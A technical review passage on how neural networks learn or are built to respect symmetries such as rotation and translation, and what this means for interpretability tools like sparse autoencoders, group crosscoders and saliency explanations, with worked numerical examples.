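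Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the loss. For each part of the loss, they computed a condition number, the ratio of its steepest curvature to its shallowest. Gradient descent makes slow progress when this number is high. Early in training, it was about a billion for EScAIP's prediction error and a million for its equivariance error. The gap was roughly a hundredfold for Proteína and tenfold for VoxMol. The calculation covered only a small subset of each network's parameters, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it.

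EScAIP is also a weak example of symmetry learned from nothing. Its hidden layers use only quantities that rotation leaves alone, such as distances, and only the last step can break the symmetry. For each edge e between two atoms, with hidden vector h, that step adds

(e_x · w_xᵀh, e_y · w_yᵀh, e_z · w_zᵀh)

to the predicted force. The prediction is equivariant when the three weight vectors w_x, w_y and w_z are equal. Suppose w_xᵀh is 1.0 and w_yᵀh is 0.9. An edge of length 1 along the x-axis then contributes a force of 1.0, and after a quarter turn to the y-axis it contributes 0.9. Training only has to bring three vectors together. With the rest of the network fixed, halving the differences between them cuts the equivariance error to a quarter, and during training the two quantities rose and fell almost in step.

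*How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined PET, a transformer with fewer constraints of this kind. PET predicts the energy of a group of atoms, the forces on them and the stress in the material. It receives the directions between atoms as well as the distances, so it has to learn rotational symmetry from augmented data. After 2,000 passes over a large materials dataset, the equivariance error was typically 10 per cent of the total error for energy, 31 per cent for forces and 26 per cent for stress.

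These percentages look much worse than those of Shen and colleagues largely because they compare the sizes of errors, whereas Shen and colleagues compare squared errors. Squaring 10, 31 and 26 per cent gives roughly 1, 10 and 7 per cent, which is close to the range for Proteína and VoxMol. Energy has the lowest percentage and is the only one of the three quantities that rotation leaves unchanged.

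Domina and colleagues also split each output into parts according to how they rotate. One part stays fixed, another turns as an arrow does, and the others follow more complicated rules. For about the first 20 passes, PET's force predictions consisted mostly of the fixed part, although a force should turn as an arrow does. Then the arrow-like part suddenly became the largest. The most complicated part of the stress appeared only after about 200 passes. For stress, the equivariance error was lowest at the start, but only because the untrained network predicted values close to zero.

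### When the data supply the rotations

Some datasets contain the same structures in many orientations even without augmentation. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network can learn rotation equivariance from such data alone, using a simulated fluid flowing between two walls. Eddies near a wall have preferred directions, while in the middle of the channel their orientations are closer to uniform. The researchers trained convolutional networks to turn a coarse velocity map into one four times finer, then measured equivariance error over the 24 rotations of a cube, which need no interpolation.

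The table gives errors in thousandths for networks trained on 1,500 samples. Its columns cover three tests: later moments of the same flow, a more turbulent flow (one with a higher Reynolds number), and the other region of the channel.

| Trained on | Network | Same flow | More turbulent flow | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Plain | 3.4 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Middle | Augmented | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
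| Middle | Built-in equivariance | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.033 |
| Near wall | Plain | 17 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Near wall | Augmented | 5.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Near wall | Built-in equivariance | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |

When each plain network is tested on flow from the region it was trained on, the one trained in the middle has a fifth of the error of the one trained near the wall, although neither was trained on deliberately rotated samples. More training samples reduced the error in both regions, and faster in the middle. Augmentation helped most near the wall, where the flow has the fewest orientations. Augmented networks still have more than a hundred times the error, on flow from their own regions, of networks with built-in equivariance, whose errors are only rounding errors.

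McConkey and colleagues also found lower equivariance error for small eddies than for large ones. This fits Kolmogorov's hypothesis that small-scale turbulence has no preferred direction even when the large-scale flow does. But small eddies also carry less energy, which limits the size of any error. The researchers accept that the trend is not a definitive test.

Navarro and Wilkinson (2026), in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, compared built-in and learned symmetry on images of liquid crystals, whose rod-shaped molecules tend to line up. The networks predicted two numbers that summarise this alignment. Rotating every molecule by an angle α rotates the vector they form by 2α, because a rod looks the same after half a turn. Seven networks with built-in equivariance obeyed this rule to within rounding error. Ordinary networks of similar size made larger prediction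 errors, with or without augmentation, and generalised less well to molecular patterns missing from their training data.

A pixel grid can't be rotated exactly by, say, a 256th of a turn, so Navarro and Wilkinson used a fixed reordering of pixels that approximates the rotation. Their networks are exactly equivariant to this reordering, not to true rotation.

### Which symmetries a transformer learns most easily

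In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked how many transformed copies of each training example a transformer needs before it treats a transformation as irrelevant. They trained small transformers, with two blocks and about 51,000 parameters, to classify objects given as sets of points. They measured accuracy on transformed test objects and how much the predicted class probabilities changed when an object was transformed.

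Shifts, rotations (with or without reflections) and uniform changes of size were easiest, and combinations of these were harder. Transformations that distort angles, such as stretching an object in one direction, were hardest, and performance on them stayed worse even with many copies.

Stretching an object might change what it is, so Santos-Escriche and colleagues built a dataset with five classes of shape that stretching cannot turn into one another: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. The transformers still struggled with the distortions.

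Another explanation is that the harder groups are bigger. A shift or a rotation in space has three adjustable numbers, and a change of size has one. Combining shifts and rotations gives six, and adding size gives seven. The distorting groups have eight, nine and twelve. The groups therefore get harder to learn as the random copies have more directions to cover. Santos-Escriche and colleagues offer this as one reason why combinations are hard, along with the accumulation of small errors and competition for the same parts of the network. Group size is probably not the only reason. On the dataset of spheres and tori, the transformers learned the group with seven numbers efficiently and the group with eight poorly, which is a large change for one extra number.

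The researchers then tested the easy transformations outside the range used in training. The networks had trained on rotations below 90 degrees, shifts of up to 1.5 units and enlargements of up to 1.5 times. The test used rotations of 90 to 180 degrees, shifts of 1.5 to 3 units and enlargements of 1.5 to 2 times. The objects originally fitted between −1 and 1 on each axis, so the larger shifts moved them well away from where they started.

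Much of the invariance extended beyond the training range. Size was the easiest to extend and translation the hardest, though translation had been among the easiest to learn within that range. The same weakness appeared in a test on small molecules, where results for large shifts also depended most on how many copies the network had seen. An analyst therefore can't infer how far a symmetry extends from how readily the network learned it. The ranges are also not equally demanding, since rotations return to their starting point, shifts can grow without limit, and a twofold enlargement is fairly mild.

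### How the mechanisms work

Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked inside the trained transformers to see what produces the invariance. Each point has a vector that every block adds to, and the running total is called the residual stream. The attention step in a block compares every pair of points, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one for each point, and adds a weighted average of information from all the points to each point's vector.

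For rotation, the comparison is what matters. The score between points xᵢ and xⱼ is proportional to xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a matrix of learned weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is an ordinary dot product, which depends only on lengths and angles, so rotating the object leaves it unchanged. The network doesn't need anything so strict. Adding the same amount to all of one point's scores has no effect on its weights, so only differences between scores have to survive a rotation R:

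xᵢᵀ(RBRᵀ − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0.

This has to hold only for the points and rotations the network receives. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies per object, the attention weights on new objects barely changed as the objects turned.

Attention weights can be nearly, but not exactly, unchanged by rotation. Take two points, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a matrix B with 1 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first point's score is 1 with itself and 0 with the second point, which gives attention weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Rotating both points by a quarter turn changes the scores to 0.9 and 0, and the weights to about 0.71 and 0.29. After a half turn, the weights are back to 0.73 and 0.27. An error this small has little effect on classification, so training does little to remove it.

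For translation, the transformers used a landmark. In the first block nearly all the attention went to a single point, often the same one however far the object had moved. The attention output pointed against the residual stream, as it would if the network were subtracting the landmark's position from every other point's. Subtraction removes a shift t because

(xᵢ + t) − (x_L + t) = xᵢ − x_L.

A weighted average of several points works as well as a single landmark, provided the weights sum to one and do not change with the shift. The residual stream is essential because it holds the position from which the network subtracts the landmark or average. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues removed the residual connections from a stripped-down transformer, it could no longer be both accurate and invariant.

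The subtraction may be incomplete. If the network subtracts only 95 per cent of the landmark's position, a shift of 1 leaves 0.05 behind and a shift of 10 leaves 0.5. The architecture makes this worse because LayerNorm rescales each point's vector to a standard spread before attention, which limits how long the attention output can be. The residual stream has no such limit, so the attention output cannot cancel a large enough shift. This probably helps explain why translation invariance extends less well than the others.

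LayerNorm helps make a network insensitive to an object's size. Doubling every coordinate doubles the spread of each point's vector, and dividing by the spread removes the change. But the network's first layer adds a constant that does not grow with the object, and the residual stream carries the original size past LayerNorm. In the second block, the trained transformers reduced the residual stream's influence by making the attention output much longer. If the residual stream has length 1 and the attention output has length 10, and both point the same way, doubling the object changes their sum from 11 to 12. If both had length 1, the sum would go from 2 to 3. The symmetry is only approximate because the residual stream still carries the object's size.

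The same building blocks appear when the output has to rotate with the object. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained transformers to predict which way the surface faces at each point. The attention output rotates with the object if the attention weights stay fixed and the matrix that carries information from each point commutes with the rotation. Only multiples of the identity commute with every rotation, and the trained matrices were not multiples of the identity. On the test objects, however, rotation hardly changed the dot products between the vectors these matrices produced, the kind of evidence CKA uses. The equivariance therefore seems to hold for objects like those in the data but not for every possible input. The layers after attention weakened it somewhat.

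The stripped-down networks show that these mechanisms are sufficient for invariance, but not that the full networks rely on them. Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave direct interventions to later work. The main patterns persisted when more attention heads or information about position were added, but all of these networks are tiny by current standards and process points in space.

### Circles in language models

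The best-known candidates for learned symmetry in language models are the circles formed by days of the week and months of the year. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They also intervened on the circles while models worked out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday, and found that these models use the circles to calculate the answer.

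One transformation replaces every weekday in a text with the next one. Doing this seven times restores the original text, so the transformation and its repeats form a group, C7. If the weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle, ρ(g) for one step rotates the circle by 360/7 degrees, or about 51 degrees.

The circle alone does not establish equivariance. Almost any seven vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are linearly independent, and a matrix then exists that sends each vector to the next and the last back to the first, whether or not they form a circle. Lenc and Vedaldi raised the same objection for images, noting that some rule nearly always exists. An even circle is stronger evidence because the rule is then a rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. A single rotation would be better evidence still if it predicted how the activations change across many sentences when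 their weekdays move forward by one.

Even then the symmetry would cover only part of what the model does. "Two days after Monday is Wednesday" remains true when both days move forward by one, but a sentence about shops closing on Sunday may become false when the day changes. A model that responded to every weekday in the same way would predict the second kind of sentence badly, so we should expect equivariance in calendar arithmetic and departures from it elsewhere. The circles are therefore best described as equivariance in a few directions of the activation space, for a limited set of inputs.

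Text itself could produce such circles without any arithmetic. Suppose that how often two months appear near each other depends only on how many months separate them, counting December and January as neighbours. In a 12-by-12 table of these frequencies, each row is the previous row shifted by one place, and the main patterns in any such table are waves that go round the year once, twice and so on. If nearby months appear together most often, the slowest wave is usually the strongest pattern apart from the constant average. Its sine and cosine place the months on a circle at intervals of 30 degrees, so a method that compresses the table into a few dimensions will recover the circle. The symmetry then comes from the statistics of the text, much as the rotations come from the turbulent flow itself. Real text will meet the condition only roughly, since December has associations that October lacks,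 so the resulting circle should be uneven.

### Differences between layers and inputs

A single figure for a whole network can hide large differences between its layers. In the convolutional classifiers that Lin and colleagues examined, equivariance fell with depth, while invariance appeared in the late layers. This pattern settled within the first ten passes over the training data. It also depended on the task. Networks that label every pixel need to recover positions, and in the U-Net, one such network, equivariance fell and then rose towards the output. Lin and colleagues attribute this rise to connections that carry fine detail from early layers directly to late ones. An encoder trained both to classify images and to label their pixels scored higher on equivariance and invariance than one trained for either task alone.

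Equivariance error also depends on the inputs, but a larger error may not mean a weaker symmetry. In the turbulence results, the plain network trained in the middle of the channel had an error of 3.4 there and 8.0 near the wall. The plain network trained near the wall had half its usual error in the middle, which was equally unfamiliar to it, so unfamiliar inputs don't explain both results. The networks with built-in equivariance make only rounding errors, and these followed the same pattern. They roughly doubled when the network trained in the middle was tested near the wall, and fell when the one trained near the wall was tested in the middle. Rounding errors tend to grow with the size of the numbers involved, so some of the change in the plain networks may also come from larger numbers near the wall. Dividing each error by the size of the output would separate this effect from a real change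 in symmetry.

An analyst fitting ρ(g) should therefore estimate it at the layer she intends to study, using inputs like those she will analyse, and then test it on held-out images and transformations. A matrix that works for small shifts of familiar objects may fail for large shifts, and one fitted in an early convolutional layer may have no close counterpart a few layers later.

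## What does a tool gain by imposing a symmetry exactly?

If a network obeys its symmetry perfectly and the analyst knows ρ(g), she can build the symmetry into her tool as a fixed rule. She can then describe the same features with a smaller dictionary and rule out explanations that change when the network's answer does not. She also learns which dictionary entries are versions of one another.

### Fewer latents and fewer examples

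The saving can be large because a plain SAE may need up to |G| latents per feature. For example, a layer might have 256-dimensional activations and 2,048 features that all change direction with each quarter turn in the group C4. Without sharing, the dictionary needs 4 × 2,048 = 8,192 latents, and their directions contain 8,192 × 256 = 2,097,152 numbers. If ρ(g) is known, the analyst can store one direction per feature and compute the other three by multiplying by ρ(g), which takes only 2,048 latents and 524,288 numbers.

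If she has to estimate the matrix for a quarter turn, that adds 256² = 65,536 numbers, and the total is still 28 per cent of the unshared dictionary. Sharing reduces the number of parameters by more when the group is bigger. Under D4 the unshared dictionary grows to 16,384 latents, while the shared one stays at 2,048 and needs only one more matrix, for the flip.

The figure of 8,192 is an upper limit because some features need fewer than four latents. An invariant feature needs one, and a feature that looks the same after a half turn, such as a straight line, needs two. If half of the 2,048 features were invariant and the rest needed four latents each, a plain SAE would need 1,024 + 4 × 1,024 = 5,120 latents.

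Sharing also makes better use of examples. Suppose a feature appears in 100 recorded images, 97 of them upright and one in each of the other orientations. A plain SAE has to fit three of its four latents to a single example each. With a shared dictionary, all 100 images help to fit the same direction. If ρ(g) is orthogonal, then

‖ρ(g)a − ρ(g)â‖² = ‖a − â‖²,

so a better reconstruction of one activation is an equally better reconstruction of its whole orbit. In an exactly equivariant network, ρ(g)a is the activation that the turned image would produce, so the analyst doesn't even have to run the turned image.

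The saving in latents depends on everything in an image turning together. A photograph may show an upright kitchen with a mug lying on its side. Rotating the photograph turns both, so no rotation makes both upright. A tool with one code per image and one ρ(g) for all its features therefore needs a second latent for the sideways mug. Cells and galaxies have no natural upright position, so a similar problem can arise. Two cells may contain the same structure at different angles, and choosing the stored version of each image as canonical does not align them. The full fourfold saving is most likely for images with one subject in a standard pose.

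### Explanations that agree across an orbit

Crabbé and van der Schaar, who argue that an explanation should share the symmetry of the model it explains, measure how far an explanation e(x) does so with two scores:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)]

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), ρ′(g)e(x)].

The sums run over the group, and ρ′(g) specifies how the explanation should transform under g. The similarity s is cosine similarity for numerical explanations and the share of matching entries for categorical ones. A perfect score is 1.

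A middling score can look better than it is because the group includes the transformation that does nothing, which always contributes 1 to the sum. Under C4, an explanation with zero similarity to the expected one after rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees would still score 0.25.

Crabbé and van der Schaar derived the conditions under which common methods are certain to score 1 on the measure that applies to them.

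| Explanation | Expected behaviour | Guaranteed when |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, from gradients or from altering parts of the input | Moves with the input | The baseline is invariant and the group only reorders the input's entries |
| Influential examples, computed from the loss | Stays the same | Always |
| Influential examples, computed from hidden activations | Stays the same | The layer is invariant |
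| Concepts detected in hidden activations | Stays the same | The layer is invariant |

Many saliency methods represent missing information with a reference input called the baseline. Unlike random noise, a black image works as a baseline for shifts because shifting it changes nothing. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the methods on exactly invariant classifiers of heart traces, molecules, point clouds, text and clothing images. Two saliency methods with random baselines, Gradient Shap and Feature Permutation, gave explanations that did not move with the input. Gradient Shap had produced the mismatched T-shirt maps. Methods based on hidden activations were consistent in invariant layers but not in layers that were only equivariant.

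In the four-unit layer, a probe that reads only the "up" unit outputs 0.9 for the upright edge and 0.1, 0 and 0.1 after successive quarter turns. As a general edge detector, it fails on three of the four orientations, even though the layer handles all four alike.

The remedy is to average the explanation over the group:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx).

Starting from a rotated image only changes the order of the terms, so the average stays the same. For the probe it is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/4 = 0.275 in every orientation, which is the layer's invariant sum divided by four. Crabbé and van der Schaar applied this averaging to concept detectors for heart traces and clothing images. Consistency rose steadily with the number of transformations in the average and became perfect when the average covered the whole group. Of the two methods, CAR needed fewer transformations to come close to perfect consistency,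 which matters for large groups because every term requires another run of the explanation method.

Simple averaging is the wrong remedy for a saliency map. Suppose a heart trace has four time steps and the correct map is (1, 0, 0, 0). As the trace shifts, so does the 1, and the average of the four maps is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which is invariant and useless. The analyst should move each map back before averaging:

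e_eq(x) = (1/|G|) Σ ρ′(g)⁻¹e(gx).

The average then moves with the input as it should, but averaging also erases any concept that depends on orientation. Crabbé and van der Schaar assume that a symmetry neither adds nor removes concepts, which is reasonable for a concept like "mug" but not for "handle on the left".

This argument assumes that the model is exactly invariant. A classifier might recognise upright mugs by their handles and mugs in the other three orientations by their rims. A faithful score for the concept "handle" might then be 0.9 for the upright mug and 0.1 for each of the others. Averaging over the group gives 0.3 for all four, which makes the explanation consistent across orientations but wrong in each one. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore advise enforcing invariance only when the model has it.

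Nearly invariant predictions may not be enough to make explanations equivariant. Ordinary convolutional classifiers trained on shifted copies of the data until their predictions were almost invariant still produced saliency maps that departed noticeably from equivariance. In a different image classifier, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. This can happen because a small, rapid oscillation in the output can have a steep slope. If shifting the input by t adds 0.01 sin(100t) to the output, the output changes by at most 0.01, but its slope changes by as much as 1. A gradient-based map that looks inconsistent may then accurately show an irregular gradient, so when a model is only nearly invariant, a low equivariance score doesn't show that the explanation method is at fault.

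### Features with an address

A plain SAE leaves the analyst to sort its 8,192 entries into families, which an exact symmetry can do in advance.

It does so most strictly in an equivariant form of sparse coding, the older technique from which SAEs derive. Sparse coding also describes an input as a sum of a few dictionary elements, but it finds the code by repeated adjustment instead of a single pass through an encoder. Shewmake, Miolane and Olshausen (2023), in *Group Equivariant Sparse Coding*, generate the dictionary from a template φ₀. Every element is a transformed copy of it, and the image is

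I = Σ a(g)φ(g) + noise, with φ(g) = gφ₀.

The coefficient a(g) gives the strength of the template at position or orientation g. Transforming the image by h moves the coefficient at h⁻¹g to g. Under C4, for example, a quarter turn changes the code (0.9, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0.9, 0, 0). The analyst can see from the code that the same feature is present at the same strength, rotated by 90 degrees.

Shewmake and colleagues prove that the inferred code must behave this way. The adjustment procedure uses only how well each copy matches the image and how much each pair of copies overlaps. The overlap depends only on the transformation that takes one copy to the other, so transforming the image relabels the equations without otherwise changing them. The equations have exactly one solution when every coefficient starts at zero, so that solution is relabelled too. The overlap's dependence on the transformation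 alone also reduces the computation needed. For 1,024 positions on a grid that wraps around at the edges, a table of all pairwise overlaps has 1,048,576 entries but at most 1,024 distinct values.

Because every coefficient has its own g, this kind of code can describe an upright kitchen with a sideways mug. Shewmake and colleagues show that moving the coefficients for one object moves only that object in the reconstructed image. They do not prove that moving one object in an image changes only the coefficients inferred for that object. Their result about inferring a code covers transformations of the whole image, and where objects overlap, moving one could change the coefficients inferred for another.

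Their experiment used artificial scenes made of shifted striped patches. They specified the dictionary and generated the scenes from their own model, so the experiment illustrates the proofs but gives no evidence about natural images. It also concerns pixels, where the effect of a shift is known exactly. Erdogan and Lucic note that one cannot impose an exact symmetry of this kind on a network's activations unless the network is strictly equivariant.

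### One code, with a block for each transformation

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) keeps the shared code but drops the fixed rule. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations from one code. Researchers introduced it to match features across the layers of a network or across different networks, and Gorton uses it to match them across transformed versions of an image.

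The encoder receives only the activation of the untransformed image and produces a code z(x). The decoder must then reconstruct the activations for every version of the image:

ψ(gx) ≈ z₁(x)D₁(g) + … + z_C(x)D_C(g) + b(g).

Each dictionary entry is a vector with one block, D(g), for each transformation g. A sparsity penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the norm of its whole vector.

The crosscoder uses one code per orbit, so a feature has the same strength in every version of the image. It does not constrain the content of each block. The equivariant version of the linear representation hypothesis replaces D(g) with ρ(g)D, so a single matrix ρ(g) transforms all the features, whereas a crosscoder has no such matrix. If a network responds weakly to one feature at 90 degrees and normally to all the others, the crosscoder can represent that in a single block. It cannot represent a weakness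 that varies unpredictably from image to image, because the strengths are the same for the whole orbit. The blocks also don't have to compose, so the block for a half turn need not follow from the block for a quarter turn.

This freedom requires more parameters. The following table uses the earlier example with C4, 256 dimensions and 2,048 features. It assumes that the images share a canonical orientation and that ρ(g) is known for the second and fourth tools.

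| Tool | Latents | Numbers in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE covering all orientations | 8,192 | 2,097,152 |
| Group equivariant sparse coding | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| Group crosscoder | 2,048 | 2,097,152 |
| One code per orbit with a fixed rule | 2,048 | 524,288 |

Sparse coding saves parameters but not latents, and the crosscoder does the opposite.

Gorton trained a crosscoder on InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, using ImageNet photographs. The group contained 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, and their mirror images. Gorton calls it D32 because it has 32 members, though it would be D16 in the convention where D4 has eight. For each photograph, she picked ten points on the activation grid, favouring those with large activations, and followed the same points as the image turned. She used only a circular region so that the corners of the rotated image would not interfere.

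Photographs contain curves at many angles before anyone rotates them, so a crosscoder can still learn several latents for rotated copies of one curve. But the blocks make these copies easy to find. Under C4, an upward-facing edge has blocks (v₀, v₁, v₂, v₃), where v₁ is the activation after one quarter turn and so on. An edge that already faces right has (v₁, v₂, v₃, v₀). Moving every block by one place makes the two vectors identical. Gorton therefore defines the similarity of two features as the highest cosine over all such rearrangements:

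S_ij = max over g of cos(D_i, gD_j).

Mirror images require a slightly more complicated rearrangement, because flipping an image reverses the direction in which later rotations appear to go.

When she plotted the features using this similarity, they fell into clusters that largely matched the families researchers had earlier identified by hand. A cluster of corners and dents ranged gradually from angular to curved. An ordinary SAE on the same layer also showed structure within families, such as the curve detectors, but the boundaries between families were less clear.

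Part of this difference may come from how Gorton measured similarity. The plot for the ordinary SAE used plain cosine similarity, which treats two rotated copies as different, while the plot for the crosscoder allowed for every rotation and flip. She also judged the clusters by eye. A fairer comparison would record how each ordinary SAE latent responds to rotated versions of many images and then search over rearrangements in the same way. Gorton worked on such a method before turning to crosscoders but did not publish its results. She notes that its vectors are very long and therefore hard to analyse.

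The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. Gorton compared the blocks within a single dictionary entry and found that a curve detector's blocks match only after a full turn, while a line detector's also match after a half turn, because a line looks the same upside down. In the four-unit layer, the edge behaves like a curve. The cosine between its upright and rotated activations is 0.22 after a quarter turn and 0.02 after a half turn. For a line detector whose activations alternate between (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5), the cosines would be 0 and 1. A single entry in a plain SAE has no such blocks to compare, so the analyst would have to run further tests to find the feature's symmetry.

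### Evidence from exactly equivariant models

Few studies have directly measured how much data an exact symmetry saves in an analysis tool, but researchers have measured the saving in models. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers to predict the motion of colliding solid objects from their positions at two earlier moments. One was a standard transformer, and the other, the Geometric Algebra Transformer, had built-in equivariance to rotations, shifts and reflections in space.

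With a fixed training budget, the equivariant transformer was more accurate than the standard transformer, and its advantage grew as the researchers reduced the number of distinct examples. But the standard transformer became just as data-efficient when they trained it for thousands of passes over a small dataset with data augmentation, which randomly transforms copies of the examples. Augmentation made no difference when the model saw each example only once.

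Augmentation did not remove the advantage in computing. With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer's error was about half that of the standard one at every budget between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The fitted curves, with C for the number of operations, are

L_standard = 1.03/C^0.268 and L_equivariant = 0.14/C^0.236.

On these curves, the ratio of the errors falls from about 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, although the exponents are uncertain enough that the ratio could be constant. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compares several architectures for predicting forces on atoms and finds instead that the advantage of equivariance grows with scale. The effect of scale on this advantage therefore probably depends on the task and the architectures. Brehmer and colleagues also counted idealised operations, and models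 with equal counts could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tests a more extreme case, in which the training data cover only some orientations. Wang's networks predict how a scene changes after an action. If the network and the scene are both exactly equivariant, and ρ(g) is orthogonal, the prediction error is the same in every orientation. The proof uses the same cancellation as the reconstruction loss. The prediction and target rotate together, so the distance between them does not change.

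The experiments agree with the theorem. The equivariant networks were equally accurate in familiar and unfamiliar orientations. For ordinary networks trained without augmentation, the worst error in unfamiliar orientations was typically 12.7 times the familiar error in a flat scene and 17.2 times in a three-dimensional one. In a separate test, an equivariant network reached an error of 0.210 with 32 examples, while the ordinary network's lowest error was 0.233, with 512 examples. This sixteenfold difference probably overstates the equivariant network's advantage, because a network of the same equivariant type generated the data.

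Wang stresses that an error can be equal across orientations and still be large. The equivariant network's error in three dimensions was about 0.43 with 512 examples, where predicting no change would score 1. When the scene contained interacting objects, an ordinary network had a much lower error than the equivariant one in familiar orientations (0.07 against 0.30), but its error grew nearly twelvefold in unfamiliar ones. Augmentation over the whole group reduced the gap between orientations to between 6 and 46 per cent. The experiments were small and run by a single author on a laptop, but the theorem does not depend on scale.

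### How much of this carries over to a frozen network?

The models in these studies imitate physical processes whose symmetry is exact or nearly exact, but an SAE imitates a trained network, whose symmetry may be only approximate. If the network is exactly equivariant and ρ(g) is orthogonal, Wang's argument applies unchanged, and an SAE fitted to upright images reconstructs the rotated ones equally well. Otherwise, the network's own equivariance error limits how accurately any rule that imposes exact symmetry can reconstruct them.

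The data savings carry over less well, because the analyst of a frozen network can make her own data. She can rotate any image and record the network's true activation, including any irregularities. In the example with 97 upright images and three others, she can put all 100 into every orientation, which gives each of the four latents in a plain SAE 100 examples. This is data augmentation, which was enough to close the data gap for Brehmer and colleagues. It takes four runs of the network per image under C4 and 32 under Gorton's group, but running the network is usually easier than collecting new images of a rare cell. The need for less data is therefore a fairly weak reason to impose an exact symmetry on a tool.

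An exact rule keeps its other advantages even when a plain SAE is trained on rotated images, because this augmentation neither shrinks the plain SAE's dictionary nor links its latents for different orientations. The exact rule does both, but it also repeats mistakes in every orientation. If the shared dictionary misses a feature in upright images, it misses that feature in all other orientations too, whereas a plain SAE may miss it in one orientation and still find it in another.

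## When does an exact symmetry misdescribe the network?

An exactly symmetric tool is wrong about a network wherever the network departs from the symmetry rule ρ(g). Before training the tool, an analyst can calculate the smallest error it could have, using only ρ(g) and the network's activations on transformed inputs.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Let h(x) be the tool's account of the activation ψ(x), and suppose that h(gx) = ρ(g)h(x) holds exactly. Once the tool has a value c for one member of an orbit, the rule determines its values for all the others, so c is the only free choice. The mean squared error over the orbit is

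(1/|G|) Σ ‖ψ(gx) − ρ(g)c‖².

If ρ(g) is orthogonal, undoing it leaves lengths unchanged, so the error also equals

(1/|G|) Σ ‖ρ(g)⁻¹ψ(gx) − c‖².

This is the mean squared distance from c to a set of points, and the average of the points always minimises it:

c* = (1/|G|) Σ ρ(g)⁻¹ψ(gx).

Any choice of c other than c* adds ‖c − c*‖² to the error. More data or longer training can bring c closer to c*, but neither can reduce the spread of the points around c*, which is the error floor. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved this bound in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* for equivariant models that learn a task lacking the matching symmetry. The proof also holds when the learning target is another network's activation.

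Suppose a unit's activation is 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8 when an image is rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. An analyst who imposes invariance must use one value for all four rotations. The best value is the average, 0.9, which differs from each activation by 0.1 and so gives a mean squared error of 0.01. Using 1.0, which is correct for the upright image, would double the error to 0.02.

A high floor, like other equivariance errors, may only mean that the analyst imposed the wrong rule. If a neighbouring unit reads 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0, a rule that swaps the two units at each quarter turn describes both exactly, and the floor drops to zero.

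### What the average hides

The unit loses a fifth of its response when the image lies on its side, but the invariant tool's value of 0.9 doesn't show this drop. The omission looks harmless because the error is only 0.01, about 1 per cent of the mean squared reading of 0.82.

If the network reports a fracture in an X-ray whenever this unit exceeds 0.85, it will find the fracture in upright and upside-down scans but miss it in sideways ones. The tool predicts 0.9 for all four scans, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the network always finds the fracture. A different value would not help, because an invariant tool must predict the same value for every orientation.

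The problem gets worse when the failing orientation is rare. The calculation above counts every orientation equally, whereas Wang and colleagues weight each input by how often it occurs. If 97 images in 100 are upright and one is in each of the other three orientations, the best invariant value is 0.996. The weighted error falls from 0.01 to about 0.0008, but the tool's error on sideways images rises from 0.1 to 0.196. An analyst who checks only the average error will miss this, so she should calculate the error separately for each orientation.

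Real classifiers have had much larger drops in accuracy. AlexNet's error rose from 43 to 75 per cent when images were turned upside down. An account that had to give one error rate for both orientations could do no better than 59 per cent, which is 16 points off for each. AlexNet dates from 2012, and more accurate classifiers tend to be more equivariant. But networks can still fail on orientations missing from their training data, as ordinary networks did in Wang's 2026 experiments.

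### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang and colleagues classify how a model's symmetry fits its task separately for each pair of an input x and a transformation g. The model's equivariance is correct at that pair if gx also occurs in the data and the right answer changes as the equivariance rule requires. It is incorrect if gx occurs but the right answer changes in some other way, and extrinsic if gx never occurs.

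A single task, such as digit classification, can contain all three. Under a half turn, a 0 remains a 0, so invariance is correct there. A 6 becomes a 9, so invariance is incorrect. An upside-down 4 is not a digit anyone writes, so invariance is extrinsic.

Incorrect equivariance causes a calculable minimum error in classification too. A classifier that ignores half turns must give a 6 and its matching 9 the same label, so it gets one of them wrong. These two digits make up a fifth of a balanced dataset, so the minimum error is 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues trained a D4-invariant network on printed digits, and its error was slightly lower than that, probably because a turned 9 differs from a 6 in some fonts. On handwritten digits, the network was also worse than an ordinary one at telling 2 from 5 and 4 from 7, pairs that can look alike after flips and quarter turns.

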